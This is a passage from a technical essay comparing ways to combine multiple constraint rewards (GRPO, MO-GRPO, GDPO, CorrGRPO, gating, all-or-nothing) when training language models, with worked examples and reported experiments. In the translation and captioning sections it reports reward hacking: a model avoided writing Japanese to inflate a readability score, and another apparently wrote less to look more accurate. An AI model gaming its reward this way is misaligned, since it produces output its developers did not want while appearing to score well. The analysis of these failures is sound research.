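| P | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Q | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Even mixture of P and Q | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |
| R | 40% | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 | 40% |

The mixture scores higher than R on each channel, and therefore on any equal-weight sum of them. But it never produces a response that meets both constraints, so a shop owner who needs one usable notice would be better off with R.

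The trouble is that average rates don't record which successes happen together. If a model meets A at rate $a$ and B at rate $b$, the rate at which it meets both can lie anywhere between

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a, b)$$

A model that meets each of two constraints 50% of the time can meet both anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time. At 90% each, the range is 80% to 90%, and it shrinks to zero as the rates approach 100%. So a perfect model maximizes both the sum of the rewards and joint success, but imperfect models with the same sum can have very different rates of joint success.

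Multiplying the channels helps only if the developer multiplies before averaging. The product of the average rates is still higher for the mixture than for R (0.25 against 0.16). If the developer multiplies the two scores within each response and then averages the products, the mixture gets 0 and R gets 0.4. When the scores are 0 or 1, the per-response product is the all-or-nothing reward, and its average is prompt-level accuracy. Joint success therefore requires combining the constraints within each response, which a scalar reward can do without separate channels.

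*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example. One action gives rewards of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance, and the other always gives (1, 1). If we average each reward and then multiply the averages, the first action scores 2.25 and the second scores 1. If we multiply the two rewards in each run and then average the products, the first action scores 0 and the second still scores 1. The survey recommends averaging first when rewards accumulate for the same user over many runs, and multiplying first when each run serves a different user.

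*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and so cares about that one outcome. Someone who asks a chatbot for a notice is in much the same position. The two calculations always agree when the scores are combined in a weighted sum, so a developer who adds the scores never has to choose between them.

How much this matters in training is less clear, because GRPO compares the responses in a group, not finished policies. If the model currently behaves like R, every response scores 2 or 0 on the sum, and both the sum and the all-or-nothing reward reinforce the responses that satisfy both constraints. The two rewards give identical advantages if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the model behaves like the mixture, every response scores 1 on the sum and 0 on the all-or-nothing reward, so all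 the advantages are zero in either case and the model learns nothing from these responses.

The sum does more harm when the model can either reliably meet one constraint or attempt both. Suppose attempts at both succeed 40% of the time, failures meet neither constraint, and the model can't improve its success rate. The sum then averages 1 for meeting one constraint and 0.8 for attempting both, so training teaches the model to meet only one. The all-or-nothing reward averages 0 and 0.4, so training teaches it to attempt both. This conflict depends on failures meeting neither constraint. If they still met one, attempting both would average 1.4 on the sum, and both rewards would favor it.

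The all-or-nothing reward has the right target, but it is sparse, which slows learning. If a model meets every constraint in 1% of its responses, 92% of groups of eight responses contain no success. Many of the methods that keep channels separate are designed to give partial credit while keeping joint success as the goal.

### Weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning use the Pareto front to describe what weighted sums miss. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If P, Q and R are the only options, all three are on the front, because R beats P on constraint B and beats Q on constraint A.

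But no weighted sum selects R. With weight $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B, P scores $w$, Q scores $1-w$ and R scores 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so P or Q always scores higher than R. On a plot of A against B, R lies below the straight line from P to Q. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) raises this as a general limitation of weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies it to language models, as a reason to change the weights during training.

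Random choice weakens this objection because it fills the dents in the front. A policy that flips a coin between P and Q scores 0.5 on both constraints, which dominates R. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every policy on the front if policies can be random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic. Language models draw their tokens at random, so the result for random policies would seem to apply to them. *Panacea* (2024) proves that it does, under assumptions the paper describes as practical, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO and supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses).

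*Dynamic Reward Weighting* takes the opposite view because, in online reinforcement learning, a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. I don't think the two results conflict. *Panacea* is about which combinations of scores some policy could achieve, and the non-linearity may still keep training from finding that policy. Ties are another problem. With equal weights, P, Q and every mixture of them score 0.5, so the sum doesn't determine which of them training reaches.

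None of this solves the shop owner's original problem. The policy that fills the dent is the mixture of P and Q, which never writes a notice that meets both constraints. The theory of Pareto fronts usually compares average scores, and those averages don't determine how often a single notice meets both constraints.

Non-linear combinations of the objectives can in principle reach trade-offs inside a dent in the Pareto front, but they are hard to train on. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports several failed attempts with PPO. In one, replacing the value model's estimates with observed returns introduced more variance than clipping could control.

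### Is a scalar reward enough in principle?

Researchers also debate more broadly whether a single scalar reward could be enough for any agent. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, planning to choose where to store them and memory to find them again. They treat reward as a scalar, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk.

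Vamplew and colleagues reply that this is too restrictive. Besides concave regions of the Pareto front, they point to strict priorities, where no gain on a less important objective can make up for a loss on a more important one. A scalar can't always represent these priorities. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its priorities change, whereas one that has seen only a total has no basis for doing so. They add that animals have many drives that work on different timescales, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days.

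A single scalar reward can express strict priorities among a short list of yes/no constraints. With three constraints, weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank responses in order of priority, because meeting the first constraint outweighs meeting the other two combined. This is harder with continuous scores, or when the priorities apply to average rates.

Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from their co-author Richard Sutton's older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. A goal that no scalar reward can express would refute Sutton's hypothesis, but it wouldn't show that maximising some other scalar reward fails to produce intelligence.

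In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling (2022) specifies the conditions that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from these conditions that a reward can't encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable outcomes. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that most multi-objective tasks can't be expressed with a scalar Markovian reward, which depends only on the current step.

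The history is less of an obstacle for a language model, because a checker can read the whole response before scoring it. But some goals still can't be expressed as a single score for each response. Suppose a developer wants the lower of the two constraint rates to be as high as possible. That lower rate is 0 for P, 0 for Q and 0.5 for their even mixture. If a reward scores one response at a time, the mixture's average reward is exactly halfway between P's and Q's, so it can't be higher than both. A developer who wants every constraint to reach a certain rate across many responses therefore has to track the channels separately or adjust the reward as the rates change.

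## What happens when each reward is rescaled before they are added?

Suppose a judge scores the tone of a notice from 0 to 100, while code returns 0 or 1 for the word limit. If a developer adds the two scores, a slightly friendlier tone outweighs the word limit. Per-channel normalisation avoids this by converting each score to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average on that channel before adding the channels. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this method in *MO-GRPO* as a replacement for GRPO's usual advantage, and Liu and colleagues proposed nearly the same method four months later as GDPO.

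### Two versions of one step

Both methods first compute a separate advantage for each channel. Response $i$ gets its score on constraint $k$ minus the group mean, as before, but now divided by $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of the group's scores on that constraint:

$$Z_{ik} = \frac{c_k(y_i) - \bar c_k}{\sigma_k}$$

MO-GRPO adds these up and uses the total as the advantage:

$$A_i = \sum_k Z_{ik}$$

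GDPO allows a weight on each channel and then rescales the totals a second time, across all the prompts in the training batch:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k Z_{ik}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

Developers have to apply weights after the rescaling. If they multiply a channel by ten beforehand, its standard deviation also grows tenfold, and the rescaling cancels the weight. Ichihara and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying any channel by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks responses but can reverse GRPO's ranking.

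Here are the four notices again, with each channel rescaled:

| Response | A: under 100 words | B: states the refund deadline | C: no exclamation mark | Total | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | +0.58 | +1.73 | −1.00 | +1.31 | +1.00 |
| y2 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| y3 | +0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| y4 | −1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −1.31 | −1.00 |

Rescaling breaks the tie between y1 and y2. Only one of the four notices states the deadline, so channel B has a standard deviation of 0.43, while channel C, which two notices pass, has 0.5. After rescaling, the gap between passing and failing is 2.31 for B and 2 for C, so y1 scores higher. It does so because fewer notices pass B, regardless of how much the shop owner cares about the deadline. If two notices had stated it, both gaps would be 2 and the tie would remain.

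GDPO's batch-level step doesn't affect ties. The totals in every group already average to zero, so the step amounts to dividing every advantage in the batch by the same number. This controls the size of the update. The total of $K$ uncorrelated channels has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$, which is 1.7 for three constraints and 3.2 for ten, so without the step, instructions with more constraints would produce larger updates. When Liu and colleagues left the step out, some runs failed to converge.

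Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO mainly because it preserves distinctions between reward combinations that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two responses and two constraints, and the first response meets neither constraint. GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the second response meets one constraint or both, while GDPO gives ±0.71 if it meets one and ±1.41 if it meets both. (They use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size.) By their count, GDPO can also produce many more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO.

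The count is weak evidence, because slightly unequal weights on a plain sum would raise it too. One of the paper's examples is also wrong. In it, three responses each meet exactly one of two constraints, and GDPO is said to give them non-zero advantages. But if the constraints are yes/no, each response's two normalized rewards are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they add to zero.

### The weights hidden in a sum

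Rescaling changes the result because a plain sum already contains weights. By definition, a response's centred score on channel $k$ equals $\sigma_k Z_{ik}$. Substituting this into GRPO's advantage gives

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\, Z_{ik}$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the summed reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call these factors effective weights and derive them for rewards that already carry a multiplier $\lambda_k$, in which case the effective weight is $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$. In the shop example, the effective weights are 0.87 for the word limit, 0.87 for the deadline and 1 for the exclamation mark. Since $\sigma_S$ is the same for every channel, the relative weights within a group depend only on how widely each channel's scores spread.

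Ichihara and colleagues reach the same conclusion through correlations. For a very large group, the correlation between channel $k$ and GRPO's advantage is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(c_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\operatorname{Cov}(c_k, c_j)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_k}$$

If the channels are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma_S$. With two such channels whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second, so the first has little effect on training. After rescaling, each of $K$ uncorrelated channels has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two channels.

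Whether the hidden weights are a fault depends on the channels' units. If one channel is a readability score and another is a judge's grade, a point on one has no particular relation to a point on the other, so giving both the same spread is a reasonable default. But if both are yes/no constraints, a point on either already means one constraint met. A plain sum then counts every pass equally, while rescaling makes a pass on constraint $k$ worth $1/\sigma_k$, which gives extra weight to constraints that nearly every response meets or nearly every response misses.

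For yes/no constraints, the size of that shift has a limit. In a group of $G$ responses, the standard deviation of a channel that varies at all lies between $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ and 1/2, so rescaling can make one constraint count for more than another by at most a factor of

$$\frac{G}{2\sqrt{G-1}}$$

That is 1.15 for groups of 4, 1.5 for groups of 8, 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64. With small groups and yes/no checks, rescaling therefore has a modest effect. The effect is large only with large groups or scores on very different scales.

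### When one reward drowns out the other

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, a toy task in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and receives noisy rewards. There were 50 options and three rewards. All three rewards measured the same underlying quality, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second also subtracted a tenth of the first. Across five random seeds, MO-GRPO found better options sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. However, the design favors rescaling because the noisiest reward is also the least informative.

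Their translation experiment is closer to real use. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference) and one for readability (jReadability). The readability scores varied more, so they dominated the sum. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid writing in Japanese, which earned high readability scores because the output contained no difficult Japanese words. For example, it rewrote a sentence about technology and working from home in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability.

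They repeated the experiment in Chinese with two of the models. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the same model before training. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
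| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO won every comparison, but the wins don't always match gains in the two rewards. After MO-GRPO training, Qwen's Japanese translations scored 0.67 on both metrics, almost the same as before training (0.67 and 0.66), but the judge preferred them 88.8% of the time. With larger models, GRPO also lost less accuracy as it improved readability, and with Qwen2.5-7B it lost none.

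Two further tests suggest that rescaling within each group matters less than the table implies. The Chinese version of Llama had the same failure as the Japanese one: 68.7% of its outputs weren't in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for text in the wrong language to the readability reward. With this penalty, the share of GRPO outputs in the wrong language fell to 1.2%, and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, only 2.5 points behind MO-GRPO with the same penalty.

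In the other test, they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and kept those numbers fixed during training. This version didn't exploit the readability reward either, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. A fixed scale needs an extra pass over the data, and it may fit some prompts badly. Llama's Japanese readability scores, for example, averaged 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

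The last experiment tested general instruction following on the AlpacaFarm dataset. One reward came from a preference model that tends to favor long answers, and the other was for staying close to the length of a reference answer.

| Model | Training | Preference reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 6.24 | 0.34 |
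| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | None | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Llama | GRPO | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

MO-GRPO kept the length reward from falling, but it barely changed either model. Ichihara and colleagues argue that this is the best outcome when two rewards conflict. The result shows that rescaling can stop one reward from rising while the other falls, which is useful, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained nothing from the training. Ichihara and colleagues also did not check whether the models followed instructions any better.

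### Tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to an outside program. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 4,000 examples with groups of four responses. One reward was 1 if the output had the required format and 0 otherwise. The other ranged from −3 to 3 and measured whether the model had chosen the right tool and arguments. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-calling benchmark.

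| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 39.20% with GRPO to 40.87% with GDPO, and the rate of correctly formatted outputs rose from 81.64% to 82.23%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to unstable training, but the scales of the two rewards may be part of the explanation. Suppose that in one group only the format varies, with half the responses passing, and that in another group half the requests are perfect and half are completely wrong. GRPO gives advantages of ±1 in both groups. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.5 in the first group and ±3 in the second, so the group in which the format varies has a sixth of the other's influence.

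The same difference in scale probably explains much of GDPO's gain here. With only four responses per group, rescaling two yes/no rewards could have changed their relative weight by at most 15%, but the correctness reward has a range of six points, so rescaling can change the balance far more. A run that only shrank the correctness reward to the range from 0 to 1 would show how much of the gain comes from matching the scales, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

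The mathematics experiment avoided this problem because both rewards were 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models with groups of 16 and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO had fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in 10, less accurate in four and tied in one.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
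|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | AIME | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | MATH | 94.1% | 93.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Olympiad | 60.2% | 59.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | AMC | 85.2% | 84.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Minerva | 52.4% | 51.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

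GDPO's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a hard competition exam, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the correctness reward in that model's GRPO run began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, so the final scores compare a stable GDPO run with a GRPO run that was getting worse. Both methods also left all three models less accurate on AIME than before training, presumably because their reasoning became shorter.

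The formula predicts the better length control. With both methods, the model learned the length limit within about 100 steps, and nearly every response met it afterward. If 15 of 16 responses are short enough and half are correct, GRPO deducts the same amount for an overlong response as for a wrong answer. Rescaling makes the deduction for the overlong response about twice as large as for the wrong answer, because so few responses break the limit. Rescaling therefore helps keep the model within constraints it has nearly mastered.

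The weights in GDPO's formula gave less control than a developer might expect. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. Gating the length reward so that only correct answers receive it gave more predictable results.

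They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code. One version had two rewards, for passing tests and for length, and another added a third for code that runs without errors.

| Benchmark | Two rewards: tests passed, GRPO | Two rewards: tests passed, GDPO | Three rewards: tests passed, GRPO | Three rewards: tests passed, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
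| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on every benchmark, though GRPO kept slightly more responses within the length limit on CodeContests and Codeforces. With three, GDPO's lead on tests almost disappeared, but it produced fewer overlong responses and fewer errors on all four benchmarks. On Codeforces, 13.6% of its responses were too long, compared with 16.9% for GRPO, and 1.8% had errors, compared with 2.5%. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark but raised GRPO's on three of the four. One possible reason is that each rescaled channel gets an equal share of the update, so adding a channel reduces the influence of the others.

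Ye and colleagues, a separate team at Apple, found a much larger effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write image captions, using three continuous scores as rewards. Training with rescaling raised the model's DCScore, which measures how accurate and complete captions are, from 43.3 to 52.0. Training with plain GRPO instead lowered it from 43.3 to 38.0. Average caption length rose from 131 to 203 with rescaling but fell to 96 with plain GRPO. Short captions contain fewer false statements, so the model trained with plain GRPO may have raised its correctness score by writing less, much as Llama raised its readability score by avoiding Japanese.

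### Rare successes and noisy scores

Rescaling has a cost when a constraint is rare because the model happened to meet it once, or because the checker made a mistake. In a group of eight, the rescaled advantages for one yes/no constraint are:

| Responses that meet it | Advantage for meeting it | Advantage for missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
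| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A single success in a group of $G$ responses gets a rescaled reward of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 3.87 in a group of 16. This can be useful, as Lambert argues for lone successes in ordinary GRPO. But ordinary GRPO amplifies the whole group, whereas per-channel rescaling amplifies one constraint relative to the others in the same response.

Suppose four of eight notices avoid exclamation marks, and none of the eight has the friendly tone the shop owner wanted. The judge wrongly credits one notice for tone, and that notice contains an exclamation mark. If the rewards are simply added, it scores 1, the same as each of the four notices without exclamation marks. After rescaling, its total is 2.65 − 1 = 1.65, while each of the four gets 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so the model learns most from a notice that meets neither constraint.

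In larger groups, rescaling can also rank a response that meets one constraint above a response that meets two. If one response in 16 meets a rare constraint and half the group meets each of two common ones, meeting the rare constraint adds 4.13 to the rescaled total, while meeting both common ones adds 4. A response that meets only the rare constraint therefore ranks above one that meets only the two common ones, although a plain sum would reverse that order. A response that meets every constraint ranks first under either method.

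Rescaling continuous scores also risks amplifying noise, because it gives even tiny differences full influence. If a judge's grades for eight equally friendly notices range from 0.80 to 0.82, the differences are mostly noise. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, 0.0001 in MO-GRPO's code, but it only prevents division by zero. A larger constant, such as 0.1, would shrink the differences between these grades to a small fraction of their rescaled size. It would shrink the signal from rare yes/no successes much less, because one success in a group of eight already gives a standard deviation of 0.33.

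Experiments on a single reward also give reason to distrust groups with little variation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on multi-step tasks and sorted the prompts by how much the reward varied within each group. As the variation fell, the part of the update that came from the task weakened, while the part from general penalties, such as the one for drifting from the reference model, stayed the same and came to dominate. Dropping the low-variation prompts before each update improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. Per-channel rescaling, which they didn't test, does nearly the opposite of their filter, because it enlarges whichever channels vary least.

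### Channels that measure the same thing

Rescaling gives every channel the same spread, but it doesn't give every underlying quality the same influence. For correlated channels, Ichihara and colleagues' result becomes

$$\operatorname{Corr}(c_k, A) = \frac{1 + \sum_{j\neq k}\rho_{kj}}{\sqrt{\sum_{j}\sum_{l}\rho_{jl}}}$$

where $\rho_{kj}$ is the correlation between channels $k$ and $j$. Suppose an instruction produces three constraints, of which two always agree, such as "states the refund deadline" and "gives the number of days". If the third is independent of them, its correlation with the advantage is 0.45, while the other two have 0.89. A plain sum double-counts in the same way. But a developer who knows that two channels overlap can give them small weights in a sum, and rescaling removes those weights unless the developer applies them again afterwards.

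Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, approach correlation from another direction. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances, so GRPO's denominator already grows when channels rise and fall together, which makes the updates smaller. Hu and colleagues consider this useful, but they object that channels with large scales dominate the adjustment. They keep GRPO's numerator and replace the covariances in the denominator with correlations:

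$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k \big(c_k(y_i) - \bar c_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

For the four notices, this gives advantages of +0.43, +0.43, −0.43 and −0.43, so y1 and y2 are still tied. Within any group, CorrGRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by one positive number. The method can therefore change how much each group counts, but not which responses it favors or the relative weights of the channels. Overlapping channels still count twice in the numerator.

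Hu and colleagues tested it against GRPO and GDPO on code generation, using seven rewards. Four of these form a chain: valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. A program with a syntax error fails all four. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
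| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other for three of the four models, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a consistent advantage for GDPO. The comparison may have put GDPO at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues give passing the tests twelve times the weight of valid syntax, but they build the weights into the rewards themselves. If they did the same in the GDPO runs, rescaling removed the weights, and valid syntax counted as much as passing every test.

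CorrGRPO does better than GDPO for all four models while leaving every tie in place, which weakens the argument that GRPO's main problem is lost distinctions. CorrGRPO changes both the relative weight of different groups and the overall size of the updates, so its gains must come from one or both of these. It wasn't better than GRPO on every measure. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 80.7% of its programs ran without errors on the main test set, compared with 85.5% for GRPO. On tool calling and on agents that must resist malicious instructions, Hu and colleagues compared CorrGRPO only with GRPO.

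A method called RDPO reduces the repeated counting caused by overlap between channels. It transforms the channels so that they are no longer correlated, then adds them.

### Four failed variants on a search agent

The most negative report is in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on a small budget. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The reward had five parts: the answer's overlap with the correct one, whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and penalties for searching, for redundant searches and for actions. A single gated reward, in which the scores for behavior depended on correctness, had worked best. Verma then tried four variants with separate channels.

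| Variant | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Five separate channels | Failed, with no measured score |
| Channels for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable, with no measured score |
| Strategy channels with a gate | Ran out of memory at about step 213, without having learned |
| A budget for each channel's contribution | Had learned nothing by about step 250 |

Verma calls the method GDPO but says it is a separate invention from Liu and colleagues' method of the same name. Both methods share the core step of rescaling each channel within the group before combining them. Verma doesn't describe a batch-level step, so the runs are evidence about per-channel rescaling in general, not a replication of Liu and colleagues' work.

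One of Verma's explanations is that the channels were correlated. A thorough search tends to produce a better-supported answer but cost more, so the feedback on support conflicts with the feedback on cost. But a plain sum has the same conflict. Verma's other explanation, dilution, fits the formulas better. If five channels are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each channel, including the one for correct answers, has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. Rescaling ensures that every channel affects training, but it also prevents the most important one from dominating unless the developer restores its weight.

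Two of the four variants that failed in a row have no score, and a third ran out of memory, so Verma is generous in regarding them as a clean negative result. The baseline is uncertain too. Its best-known result, 66.7% on the question set TriviaQA, came from about 36 questions, and two later evaluations on 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. The runs are a reason to doubt that rescaling is a safe default, but they don't show that it caused the failures.

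### When rescaling should help

Rescaling helps most when the scores come in arbitrary units and the developer wants them to count about equally. The clearest gains in these experiments were in translation, captioning and tool calling, which all involved at least one score that wasn't just yes or no. Even then, a fixed scale measured once may give most of the benefit, with less risk of amplifying noise in groups where the responses barely differ.

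When every constraint is a yes/no check that code performs reliably, the rewards are already on the same scale. Rescaling then mainly strengthens feedback on constraints that the model almost always or almost never meets. This should prevent lapses on a constraint the model has nearly mastered, such as a length limit, and the mathematics results suggest that it does.

Rescaling probably hurts training when a rare success is likely to be a judge's error. The risk is clearest for soft constraints, because judges often credit responses that lack the required content. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when reward models differ in reliability. They suggest weights that reflect confidence in each model, but leave the choice of weights to later work. In the shop example, the word count could get full weight and the judge's verdict on tone a smaller weight, with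 both applied after rescaling.

Rescaling should also hurt when one requirement matters far more than the rest, as correctness did for Verma's search agent. Weighting the rewards can help, but Liu and colleagues had to cut the weight on length to a quarter before the model's behavior clearly changed. Unless the weights differ greatly, a response can make up for failing an essential constraint by meeting enough minor ones.

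## Should some constraints count only when others are met?

The shop owner can't use a notice that omits the refund deadline, even if its punctuation is good. A developer can build this priority into the rule that combines the channels, but fewer responses receive any reward as the rule gets stricter.

### Five rules, four notices

The table shows the four notices' scores under the main options. The weighted sum counts the deadline twice. The gate counts constraint C only if the notice states the deadline, so the score is A + B + B × C.

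| Response | Constraints met | Average | Weighted sum | Minimum or product | All-or-nothing | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | A, B | 0.67 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| y2 | A, C | 0.67 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y3 | A | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y4 | C | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With yes/no scores, the minimum, the product and all-or-nothing are the same rule, which gives all four notices zero and so provides no signal.

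With the gate, GRPO's advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training reinforces only the notice with the deadline. But y2 now ties with y3, even though y2 meets every constraint y3 meets and also avoids exclamation marks. The only notice that passes the gate has an exclamation mark, so no notice gets credit for C and the model learns nothing about punctuation from this group. The gate doesn't apply to the word limit, so a short notice without the deadline still scores as much as a long notice that includes it.

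The rules differ more when a judge gives graded scores. Suppose one notice scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three constraints, and another scores 0.6 on each. The first has the higher average (0.67 against 0.60), but the second has the higher product (0.22 against 0.16) and the higher minimum. With the minimum, the reward rises only when the weakest score improves. With the product, any improvement raises the reward, but the reward shrinks quickly as constraints are added. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35.

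### All-or-nothing at Amazon

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, one of which teaches instruction following with GRPO. Programs or a judge score each rubric item separately, but this stage combines the scores into a single yes-or-no reward that requires passing every item.

The training data kept this reward from usually being zero. It consisted of 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six constraints that code can check, and 13,000 conversations with an average of 2.7 rubric items. The team dropped prompts that the model already passed more than 80% of the time and those that a larger teacher model failed all four times.

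They also left out optional items, which in their experience add noise and encourage longer responses. When they tried rubrics of about ten items that included optional content, the model wrote long, redundant responses that covered as many items as possible. With required items only, the average length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600, because padding earned no reward and sometimes broke a constraint.

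Short rubrics also keep an all-or-nothing reward from becoming too sparse. If a model meets each item 70% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all the items in 34% of responses when there are three, but in only 3% when there are ten. If responses are sampled in groups of 16, the size the team used, about 0.1% of groups would have no response that meets every item on a three-item rubric, compared with 63% on a ten-item rubric.

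After 90 training steps, prompt-level accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.5% on IFEval, from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench, another test of code-checkable constraints, and from 45.5% to 62.9% on AdvancedIF. The score on Multi-Challenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, rose from 31.1% to 55.8%. Chang and colleagues didn't run the same stage with partial credit, so these large gains show that all-or-nothing reward can work, but not that it works better than partial credit.

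### Against the fraction of constraints met

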